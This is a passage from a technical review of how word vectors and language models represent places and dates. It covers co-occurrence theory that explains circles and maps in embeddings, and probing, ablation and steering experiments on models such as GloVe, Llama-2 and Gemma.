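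Konkol and colleagues' results for different word vectors support this account. LSA, which counts words that share a whole document, had the smallest error. Skip-gram vectors had an error of 1,985 km when trained on the five words on either side of a name, 2,279 km when trained on two words on either side, and 3,240 km when trained only on words with a grammatical link to the name. Wider contexts contain more about the subject of the text, and they produced better maps. LSA also differs from skip-gram in other ways, but the three skip-gram versions differ mainly in their contexts.

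Explicit directions seem to matter much less. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) invented maps of 20 cities and generated texts containing only statements such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". Every pair of cities came up equally often in half the texts, while nearby pairs came up more often in the other half. They ran four standard methods, including LSA and GloVe, on three maps and two kinds of statement. When nearby pairs were more frequent, 23 of the 24 reconstructions matched the original map significantly, compared with only 2 of 24 when all pairs were equally frequent, although the statements contained just as much geographic information.

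The evenly sampled texts did contain enough information to recover the maps, since Avery and colleagues did so with another method, which stores every statement separately and works out a word's meaning only when that meaning is needed. Language models may differ from word vectors here, because a Transformer processes whole sentences and could in principle learn from the statement that one town lies north of another. The experiment can't show whether real models do this. Its texts also contained no words for climate or food, so it doesn't test how well shared vocabulary alone can place cities.

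Shared vocabulary reflects culture as well as distance, which leads to mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' regression put Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are. It also moved Panama, El Salvador and Nicaragua towards South America. In the original vectors, Mexican cities were much too close to Spanish ones.

### British spellings and tropical diseases

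To find which words are associated with latitude or longitude, Barenholtz computed how similar each common word's GloVe vector is to every place's vector, then correlated these similarities with the places' coordinates. On the released world list, British spellings go with eastern places, the names of US universities with western ones, and tropical terms with southern ones, with correlations reaching 0.45.

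British spelling can help predict longitude on this list indirectly, because it separates texts about the United States from texts about most of the rest of the English-speaking world. If we use a rough central longitude for each continent, knowing only whether a place is in the Americas would explain about two-thirds of the variance in longitude. A probe could therefore score fairly well on longitude using features that don't help determine whether Warsaw is east of Berlin.

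The first version of the study ran the same search for temperature on 86 cities and more than 17,000 words. "Dengue", "cyclone" and "coconut" were most typical of warm cities, with correlations just above 0.6. "Chemist" (−0.67), "physicist", "violinist", "skiing" and "polar" were typical of cold ones. With so many words and so few cities, chance could produce correlations of about 0.4, so the weaker correlations on such a list are not very reliable. A simpler test, which needs no search, measured how much closer each city's vector is to "cold" than to "warm". This difference correlated with the city's latitude at 0.61.

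Among 194 historical figures, the words "ancient", "greek" and "mythology" were associated with early births, and "industrial" and "revolution" with late ones. The difference between a figure's similarity to "modern" and to "ancient" correlated with year of birth at 0.63.

### Removing country names

A correlated word may only accompany the words that matter, so Barenholtz also removed whole categories of vocabulary. For country names, Barenholtz took the GloVe vectors of 68 words, found the 20 directions along which they vary most, deleted those directions from every place's vector, and trained a new probe on the result. Removing any 20 directions does some damage, so Barenholtz repeated the procedure with 200 sets of random words, matched for number, frequency, capitalisation and vector length.

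The probe started with an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The table shows how much R² fell, with the average drop for matched random words in brackets.

| Words removed | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Compass directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
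| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

Country names matter most, but the probe keeps about four-fifths of its R² without the country-name directions. Climate words matter a little for latitude but not for longitude, as one would expect. Words like "north" and "west" matter no more than random words.

The effects were larger in the first version, which used 100 cities. Removing country names cut R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.30, and removing climate words cut R² for temperature from 0.47 to below zero. The difference is probably due to redundancy. Country names, spellings, institutions and surnames carry some of the same information, which a probe refitted on nearly 27,000 places can find in the remaining directions but a probe trained on 80 cities can't.

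Redundancy also explains why these deletions reduce R² so little, whereas R² fell almost to zero when everything the country label predicts was removed from a language model's hidden states. Deleting the directions in which country names differ removes only the most obvious information about a place's country.

### Small places and short periods

Vocabulary shared across a country can't order the towns inside it, and GloVe's within-country correlations on the released list are close to zero. Text can still contain information about location within a country, since LSA recovered a rough layout of Louwerse and Zwaan's 50 US cities and of the 48 Chinese cities. Those were big cities with names that mostly mean one thing. The world list is full of lakes, railway stations and small towns whose names can only be represented in GloVe by combining words like "lake" and "station". It is still an open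 question whether word associations could place them if each had its own vector, but the entity vectors suggest that they could, because they order places within countries to some extent.

Neither of two studies clearly shows that places are easier to locate when texts mention them more often. Louwerse and Zwaan concluded that they are, because the whole-map correlation was usually higher for cities that a newspaper mentioned more. But their groups of frequently mentioned cities had only five to ten members, and small maps can easily fit each other by chance. For random points, the correlation should average about 0.30 with ten cities and 0.46 with five, and the five cities that the *Los Angeles Times* mentioned most scored 0.41. Konkol and colleagues plotted LSA's errors against the number of times each name occurs in Wikipedia and found no clear relation.

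Counting names is a poor way to measure how much text there is about a place. When Konkol and colleagues examined the worst errors, they found cities with more famous namesakes. Kobe was confused with the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck, North Dakota, with the German chancellor. More mentions of the name make these errors worse.

Barenholtz's comparison of places with and without an entity vector avoids some of this, because the vector depends on Wikipedia's coverage of the place itself. Llama-2-7B had an R² of about 0.90 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on the others. GloVe's R² fell from 0.48 to 0.34 for latitude and from 0.55 to 0.28 for longitude. Obscure places seem harder for both the language model and word vectors, but having an entity vector is only a crude sign of how much text about a place a model was trained on. A proper test would count mentions of each place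 in the model's training data, excluding namesakes, and compare places within the same country.

For dates, vocabulary reveals the era and little more. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into three eras, with breaks at the years 500 and 1400. A predictor given only the era had an R² of 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.50 for GloVe. Subtracting each era's average vector reduced GloVe's R² to 0.04, so almost all of its predictive power comes from imperfectly identifying the era.

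Part of the reason may be that texts about a historical figure cover a whole life and its aftermath. Someone who died in 1610 and someone who died in 1690 can both appear near "king", "plague" and "colony", and modern historians describe both in the same kind of prose. Llama-2-7B hardly does better than word vectors within a century, but its lead within countries is much larger, so shared vocabulary leaves the most unexplained there.

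## How distances in text produce maps, timelines and circles

Shared vocabulary explains why two Norwegian ports have similar word vectors, but not why the vectors for months form a circle or why a linear map can turn a place's vector into a latitude. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive both from the assumption that how often two words of the same kind appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance in time or space between what they name.

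### Word vectors as eigenvectors

The theory starts from counts. Let P_i be the share of a text's words that are word i, and P_ij the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. (Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart and give closer pairs more weight.) If the two words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Their normalised co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

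This is 0 for independent words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance, and it always lies between −2 and 2. If January and February appear together three times as often as chance, their entry is 1.

To a good approximation, Word2Vec chooses its vectors so that the inner product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is close to the pair's entry in M. With 25,000 words and a few hundred numbers per vector, it can't match every entry, and the closest fit uses the main eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list with one number per word. Multiplying it by M changes only its scale, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. The vector for word i is then

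w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), √λ₃ φ₃(i), …)

Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues spread the words out most. To see the shape of the months alone, a researcher takes their 12 vectors, subtracts the average and computes principal components. If the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, these components depend only on the 12-by-12 part of M for the months.

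### Four seasons by hand

The calculation is short enough to do on paper for four seasons. Suppose that a season's entry in M is 1 with itself, 0.3 with each neighbour and −0.4 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Spring | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Autumn | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

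Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This pattern is called translation symmetry because moving every season on by one leaves the table unchanged.

Now multiply the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which is 1 for winter and −1 for summer. The winter row gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, the spring row 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the summer row −0.4 − 1 = −1.4 and the autumn row 0. The result is 1.4 times the pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4. There are four eigenvectors in all:

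| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0 |

Subtracting the average removes the constant pattern, and the alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of 0, so two coordinates remain. We scale each remaining pattern to length 1 and multiply it by √1.4, which puts winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). The seasons lie exactly on a circle, in order and 90 degrees apart.

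The two middle patterns are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. Waves like these, called Fourier modes, appear for any number of evenly spaced items on a cycle, because shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. The symmetry fixes the patterns, so the similarities determine only their sizes.

The calendar circle comes first among the components only because words for nearby times appear together more often than words for distant ones. If opposite seasons appeared together more often than neighbouring ones, with a row of (1, −0.4, 0.3, −0.4), the alternating pattern would have the largest eigenvalue, 2.1, and the main component would group winter with summer.

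### Circles, open curves and sheets

A slow wave has similar values at neighbouring items, so the high similarities between neighbours add up to a large eigenvalue, while a fast wave changes sign between neighbours and the contributions cancel. Karkada and colleagues found that the normalised co-occurrence of two months or two years falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If it falls as exp(−distance/σ), the variance along a wave of frequency k is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²). Among the faster waves, doubling the frequency therefore cuts the variance to about a quarter.

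For the months of the year, the two largest components are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle a year, and together they make a circle. The next two components each complete two cycles a year. In a three-dimensional plot, adding one of them as the third axis makes the circle rise and fall twice on the way round, like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

A range of years has two ends, so its waves need not complete a whole number of cycles, and they no longer come in pairs. The first component mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, turning back a little near each end. The second is high in the middle of the period and low on either side. Plotted against each other, the two components form an open loop, and the faster waves add ripples along it. This explains the near-circle that Engels and colleagues found for the years of the 20th century.

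For states on a map, the slowest waves vary gradually across the country in two different directions. Together they arrange the states in a sheet, which the faster waves bend.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. It showed that when co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, the components are spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates of each point, the same targets that worked for Llama-3 in *There is a globe in your LLM*.

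### Why a linear probe can read the coordinate

If the components are waves, a linear probe can build the coordinate itself from them, because a weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. For positions x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …]

This is the Fourier series of f(x) = x. The wave with n cycles explains 6/(π²n²) of the variance in x, which is 61% for the first wave, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A probe that can see only the slowest waves computes a truncated version of the series, and the waves it lacks account for its error. (With only a few points on the cycle, the first wave explains slightly more. This is where the R² of 0.66 for a probe that reads weekdays as 1 to 7 comes from, as well as the 63% for a digit circle.)

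For a single periodic dimension with many evenly spaced items, Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe on the r largest components has an error of at most

(6/π²) / (r/2 − 1/2)

where the error is the share of variance left unexplained, or 1 − R². With r = 21, which covers the constant and ten pairs of waves, the bound is about 0.06. R² is therefore at least 0.94, however many items lie on the cycle.

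Maps need more components. In D dimensions, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows with the Dth power of that frequency, so the bound shrinks only as r^(−1/D). In two dimensions, the bound is 0.32 at r = 21, and reaching 0.06 takes about 360 components. For an ideal periodic grid, 300 components would guarantee an R² of 0.93. Barenholtz's probes on 300 components of Llama-2-7B scored somewhat lower, as expected, because many of the largest components in real hidden states encode something other than location.

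A timeline is easier to read than a cycle because the sum of waves doesn't have to jump from the last value back to the first. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over half the period, the theory's first component alone explains about 95% of the variance in the year.

Karkada and colleagues tested the decoding on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted an unpenalized least-squares probe on 60 random years, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of components. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. As the number of components approached the number of training years, the training error vanished and the test error rose sharply, as happens when a probe has just enough weights to fit all its training data. A ridge penalty removed this peak in test error. The results support the predicted rate but aren't a strict check of the bound,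 because the bound assumes a cycle and these years have two ends.

The wave account also fits some of the scoring results for places. Detail within a country depends on fast waves, which vary least from name to name. Short word vectors therefore tend to lose these waves, and a ridge penalty shrinks what remains of them. This may be one reason GloVe hardly orders places within countries. The account would also help explain the poor scores on continents left out of the fitting, because many different sums of waves can match a coordinate over the part of the map used for fitting but diverge elsewhere.

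### Tests on word vectors and language models

The Wikipedia vectors come from 2.7 billion words of English text. Karkada and colleagues estimated how fast co-occurrence falls, used that rate to predict the curves, and compared them with the vectors' principal components. The shapes matched for months, for the years from 1700 to 2020, and for the 365 dates of the calendar, after the researchers had turned each phrase such as "January 1" into a single word. The curve for years has small kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years, which slightly breaks the symmetry.

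Most of these comparisons rely on plots, but Storan and colleagues give figures for the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. The interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variance in their normalised co-occurrence. The months' positions on the first four components had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the theory's predictions, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month labels. A typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, close to the 30 and 60 that perfect symmetry would give.

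Language models show similar shapes. Karkada and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 2B short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and plotted the hidden states. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve. But some of the structure comes from the tokenizer, which splits years into digits. As a result, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states despite being a century apart.

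The evidence for maps is rougher. The 48 contiguous US states don't lie on a regular grid, so no formula gives their waves. Karkada and colleagues instead assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres, chose the decay rate by eye and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The resulting slow variations across the map resembled those in Wikipedia vectors, in Google's text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, they first set aside the largest component, which separated states with two-token names, like West Virginia, from the rest.

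These comparisons show that language models have the geometry the theory predicts for word vectors, but not that co-occurrence caused it. Showing that would require training a language model on altered text. The next experiment alters the co-occurrence statistics, but only for word vectors.

### A circle of months that never meet

If the month circle depended on sentences that mention two months together, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the entry for every pair of months in the table M to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computing new vectors with 1,000 numbers per word.

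The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left "May" out of this analysis because of its other meaning.) The inner products of the new vectors were also close to the month-to-month entries that the researchers had deleted. Vectors with all 25,000 dimensions would reproduce the zeros left by the deletion, so the compression restores the missing information.

Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the months. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and the reverse is true for "beach" and "hurricane". The table's rows for December and January therefore stay similar even if the two months never appear in the same sentence.

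In mathematical terms, the time of year t is a latent variable, one that influences the text without being counted directly. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time t_i, and its frequency over the year is

P(i | t) = P_i × [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is positive near 0, negative half a year away and averages to zero. If words depend on one another only through the season, then

P_ij / (P_i P_j) = 1 + the average over the year of g(t − t_i) × g(t − t_j)

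The average depends only on the gap between t_i and t_j, so the model implies the translation symmetry that the theory had assumed until now. For example, say the frequency of every seasonal word follows a cosine, 50% higher than average at its peak and 50% lower half a year later. Two words with the same peak then appear together 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5% less often.

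Each such effect is small, but every seasonal word contributes to the same yearly waves, so the waves' eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Pairs of months fill only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Changing them can shift an eigenvalue by only a limited amount, which matters less as the seasonal vocabulary grows.

A smaller test supports this. Karkada and colleagues kept only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to 0, and the months came out in the right order. The order was wrong when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The 100 most seasonal words gave a very accurate reconstruction, while random words helped much less. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how their vectors related to the months, so the test shows that such words are enough to recover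 the order, but not how common they are.

Geography probably works the same way, which would fit the modest effect of removing country names from GloVe.

### Uneven distances and changing contexts

The proofs apply only to models with one fixed vector per word, and they rely on simplifying assumptions. The simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in real text about half are negative. A weaker assumption gives the same shapes, though Karkada and colleagues say the simplification is why their predictions usually get the overall size of the components wrong.

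Distances can also be uneven. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured the distances between years of the 20th century along their curve in GPT-2 small. The order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. The distances fitted a scale of log(2019 − year) with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

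This conflicts with a strict reading of translation symmetry, in which a one-year gap is the same distance anywhere on the timeline. The symmetry could still hold on a logarithmic scale, but then the theory needs the right scale as an input. For calendar dates in OpenAI's text embeddings, Modell and colleagues found that ordinary distance round the year fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97.

Texts may group places by continent and country more than by distance in kilometres. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to categories, where co-occurrence depends on the number of steps between two words in a family tree of concepts. The main components then separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and finer branches later. If texts do group places by continent and country,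 the vectors for places should have a similar structure, and a probe could read rough coordinates from it without the smooth sheet that the wave theory describes. The probes' difficulty with the order of places within countries leaves this possibility open.

A theory of fixed vectors also can't explain how context corrects a word's representation. "May" is also a common verb, which pulls its fixed vector away from the month circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place through every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer.

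Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, prompted seven large open models about 188 stars, constellations and other objects, with phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted linear maps from the eight largest components to positions on the celestial sphere, leaving out one object at a time. In six of the seven models, the best layer had an R² of 0.65 to 0.85, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees, about the radius of a constellation. With prompts on other topics, such as an object's age or who discovered it, the map almost disappeared from those eight components.

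Storan and colleagues traced the same pattern to a particular kind of text. In their 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no relation to distance in the sky (correlation 0.01). But in four old astronomy books totaling only 131,000 words, the vectors of 39 objects formed a rough celestial sphere. Their average cosine similarity to the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Some of this match came from selection, because the researchers had picked the four books out of 24 for having co-occurrences that tracked real positions. The contrast still suggests that text can have the necessary symmetry in one genre and lack it overall. A prompt about stargazing may bring out what a model learned from that genre.

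### Geometry that depends on training

Symmetric statistics don't produce a circle in every network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and then rebuild a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage. When the compressed version had 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with. Sharing directions is useful when space is short, because the presence of "December" then helps the network rebuild "Christmas". As they enlarged the compressed version, the months moved towards directions at right angles to one another and the circle faded, though the text was the same. Roman numerals kept their order up to larger sizes. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training language models, favours shared directions.

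Maps can also form without any co-occurrence pattern. Prieto and colleagues trained another network on pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than another. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Removing the directions the probe uses cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%.

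Here the map formed because coordinates are an efficient way to answer the questions, and the training answers contained the geographic information. A language model also has to predict sentences about which town lies north of another, so it could acquire a map either way, or both ways. We can't tell from a map's shape alone which way produced it.

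## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A map's shape doesn't show whether the model uses it either. The small network that Prieto and colleagues trained mostly failed without its map, but a large language model has more ways to reach an answer. It might give 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year because those digits often follow his name in biographies, without using the timeline that a probe reads from the same hidden state.

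### Three interventions

Let h be a hidden state, μ the average hidden state and d a direction of length 1, such as the direction of a probe's weights for year of birth. Ablation removes the differences between states along d:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies this formula to the direction that separates one language from another. After the change, a probe along d gives the same reading for every name, and everything at right angles to d stays the same. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron by setting its activation to zero. If the model relies on the information, its predictions should get worse where the quantity matters and hardly change elsewhere.

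Removing the direction a probe reads may leave the model's predictions unchanged because the model has a second copy of the information, or because later layers compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. If predictions get worse, the cause may be another feature that shares the direction. Zeroing a neuron can also make predictions worse if the neuron is rarely near zero in that context.

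Steering moves the state instead:

h′ = h + αd

This test is sharper because a positive α should make the stated year later and a negative α should make it earlier. But steering may put the model in a state that real text never produces, and broken output can be scored as a success. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when instructions conflict. In one setting, 98.3% of the steered outputs were repetition loops, yet the automatic success score was 0.276, about twice the unsteered model's 0.132.

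The third test repeats the push, at the same length, in random directions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so a random push contains almost nothing of d. If it changes the output as much as the push along d does, the effect comes from the disturbance and not from the quantity. This test is easy to pass, though, because later layers may respond only weakly to a random push. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a random push goes mostly where they hardly vary. Pushing along a direction fitted to some other quantity is a stricter test.

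### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is a person's birth year plus a measure of fame, and the second is the fame alone. The best probe for birth year has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves the year. Two equally famous people born in different years differ only in the first number, but pushing a state along (1, −1) also lowers the second, so it makes the person more obscure as well as later born.

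Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions, ranging from one that corrects for such unrelated variation to the plain difference between the average states of two classes. For a fair comparison, they scaled each push to have the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. They tested only truthfulness and sentiment, but the same reasoning applies to places and dates.

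For a continuous quantity, the counterpart of the plain difference is the covariance between the hidden states and the target. A ridge probe with a heavy penalty points along this covariance, as does the seed-pair axis, but one with a light penalty can point in a quite different direction. So if shifting the hidden states along a probe's weights doesn't have the expected effect, the choice of direction may be the reason.

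### Space and time neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward block has input weights, which determine how strongly a hidden state activates it, and output weights, which it adds to the hidden state in proportion to its activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

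They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would reveal the decade. Then they fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values on every token. Changing this one neuron changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). For comparison, they repeated this with nine other neurons from layer 19. Those neurons' output weights may not be equally large, so the interventions may have differed in size.

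They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles, and for each neuron listed the ten predictions whose loss rose most. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so a rise of 2 means this probability fell to about a seventh of its original value.

| Neuron | The ten predictions that suffered most | Rise in loss |
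|---|---|---|
| Space, L20.7573 | All about climate, seven of them climate classes such as "Aw" | 1.76 to 2.11 |
| Space, L20.7423 | "Europe" five times, "Western" and "Southern" once each | 1.07 to 1.97 |
| Time, L18.9387 | Nine song or album titles, mostly from the early 1990s | 1.25 to 2.25 |
| Time, L19.3610 | Mostly titles, plus digits of two years | 0.81 to 1.08 |

Climate classes depend on latitude, so the first row fits a space neuron. But a neuron that responds to tropical subject matter would produce the same list. The ten worst cases from a large body of text will also look striking for many neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report an average effect or any ablations of comparison neurons.

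"Language Models Represent Space and Time" calls the existence of space and time neurons very strong evidence that the model uses these features. Its interventions test four of the model's roughly 350,000 neurons on three prompts. They show that these neurons can affect the output, but not how often the model relies on them.

### Changing birth years and release dates

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested more names and properties. They asked Llama-2-13B for numerical facts about 1,000 well-known people or places per property and recorded its answers, right or wrong. Then they used partial least squares, which finds the few directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with those answers. The first is the covariance direction. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional hidden states predicted the stated birth year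 with an R² of 0.91. Across the models and properties they tested, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best R².

They steered the answers by adding multiples of one component at a time to the hidden states of 100 held-out names per property. Because of self-repair, they changed five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once. Along the fifth birth-year component, the model's answer for Popper's birth year rose from 1880 to 2012 in almost perfect order. Along the first component, the answers fell between 1619 and 1941 and were less orderly.

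The size of the change was harder to control. For the German town of Zittau, the unedited model gave a population of 40,000. The first small step upwards produced 10 million, and larger steps produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps to numbers common in its training data, such as the populations of China and the world.

Their main measure, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated value, averaged 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest of the six main properties to decode, with an R² of 0.43, yet it was one of the easiest to steer. The measure ignores how far the stated value moves, so a push that shifts every date by two years can score as well as one that shifts them by two centuries.

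Pushing along a direction for one property also had large side effects on the model's answers about others, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. In Llama-2-7B the figures were 0.53 and 0.65. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed these side effects. Some overlap makes sense, because someone born later should also die later, but it extends well beyond such pairs. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the properties partly share a general scale from small to large.

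Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, steered Llama-2-7B's hidden states for dates along a curve instead of a straight line. The method learns several functions of the release year that a linear map can predict well from the hidden states, then finds how the hidden states change with each function. Combining the results for three functions gives a curve with a separate steering vector for each year. For 1,400 songs, films and books, Modell scaled the vector for each target year from 1950 to 2020 to 100 times its fitted size and added it at the last token of the work's title.

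The model became more likely to answer within two years of the target, but success was partial and depended on the target year. The chance that it answered with a year at all hardly changed, except for targets in the 1950s, so the large push didn't simply break the output. Modell compared the results with the unsteered model but not with random pushes.

Steering worked best in layers 8 and 14, fell off sharply after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, even though a probe can still read the date there. This is probably because attention has by then copied what the model needs from the title to later tokens, as happens with weekdays in calendar questions. So if steering fails in a late layer, that doesn't show that the model never used the date.

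Researchers have mostly studied other questions in newer models. An and colleagues, for example, steer along a curve of historical periods, but their periods are styles of writing, not dates that a model states.

### Moving cities

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran the most direct test on places, using GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa (1.5 billion). They changed a city's hidden state in small steps that moved a probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates or further from them.

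In the first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved hidden states in earlier layers towards the city's true coordinates and fell when they moved them away. Adding random noise made no difference. They also moved the hidden states for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

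The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a city's true coordinates are nearly enough to identify its country, and writing them into the hidden state may add information that the model didn't have. The experiment shows that a new classifier can still read this information at the last layer, but not that the model uses it.

The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions, with prompts that ended "is located in the country of". Moving the city's state in layer 12 towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018. Moving it away lowered accuracy by 0.496, to nearly zero, which implies that the model had originally got only about half the countries right. That left plenty of room for improvement, although Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates couldn't help much because the model was already close to its best.

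Damage to the hidden state could explain the difference between the two results. Steps towards the true coordinates get smaller as the probe's error shrinks. But 80 steps in the opposite direction can take the state far from anything the model normally produces. Chen and colleagues report the random-noise comparison only for the classifier. A better test would be to change the hidden state so that the probe places Tokyo in Buenos Aires, then check whether GPT-Neo itself answers "Argentina".

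### Numbers that the model holds but ignores

Arithmetic allows more exact predictions. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the hidden state of one digit with the state from the same position in 9999. Doing this at the 7 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number were 5698. A probe at that position can read the number formed by the digits so far, which is 999 for the inserted state, but the model used only the digit 9.

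A probe can also read the first number from the words that follow it, but replacing the states of those words had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, at most positions, the model has merely memorised the value. This agrees with experiments that patched digit circles and the number helix, where researchers changed the answer by editing the number's own token.

Zhu and colleagues tested the sum itself by pushing hidden states along the weights of a probe for the model's answer. In layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger for 73% of 1,000 questions, far more than when they added a scaled copy of the hidden state. This is a loose standard because any increase counted, including one from 6455 to 12515. The same change produced gibberish in layers 0 to 5 and left the answer unchanged in layers 25 to 30.

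When they instead made the smallest change to the hidden state that would set the probe's reading to a new value, the model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that the change took the hidden state out of its valid range, but it may have been too small to affect the answer. Its size is the desired change in the reading divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. With a light ridge penalty, those weights can be large, which makes the change small.

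Cacioli compared layers using questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. The pushes followed the log-magnitude direction from the probe fitted to only 26 numbers, so that direction is uncertain. Distances between hidden states best match a logarithmic scale at layers 23 and 22 in this table.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Effect relative to random directions |
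|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.22 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 |

Cacioli's text gives the change at layer 23 as 0.011, with the same ratio. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that do the comparing. In Llama, the layers differ clearly, but even the larger effect is less than three percentage points. In Mistral, the two ratios are close.

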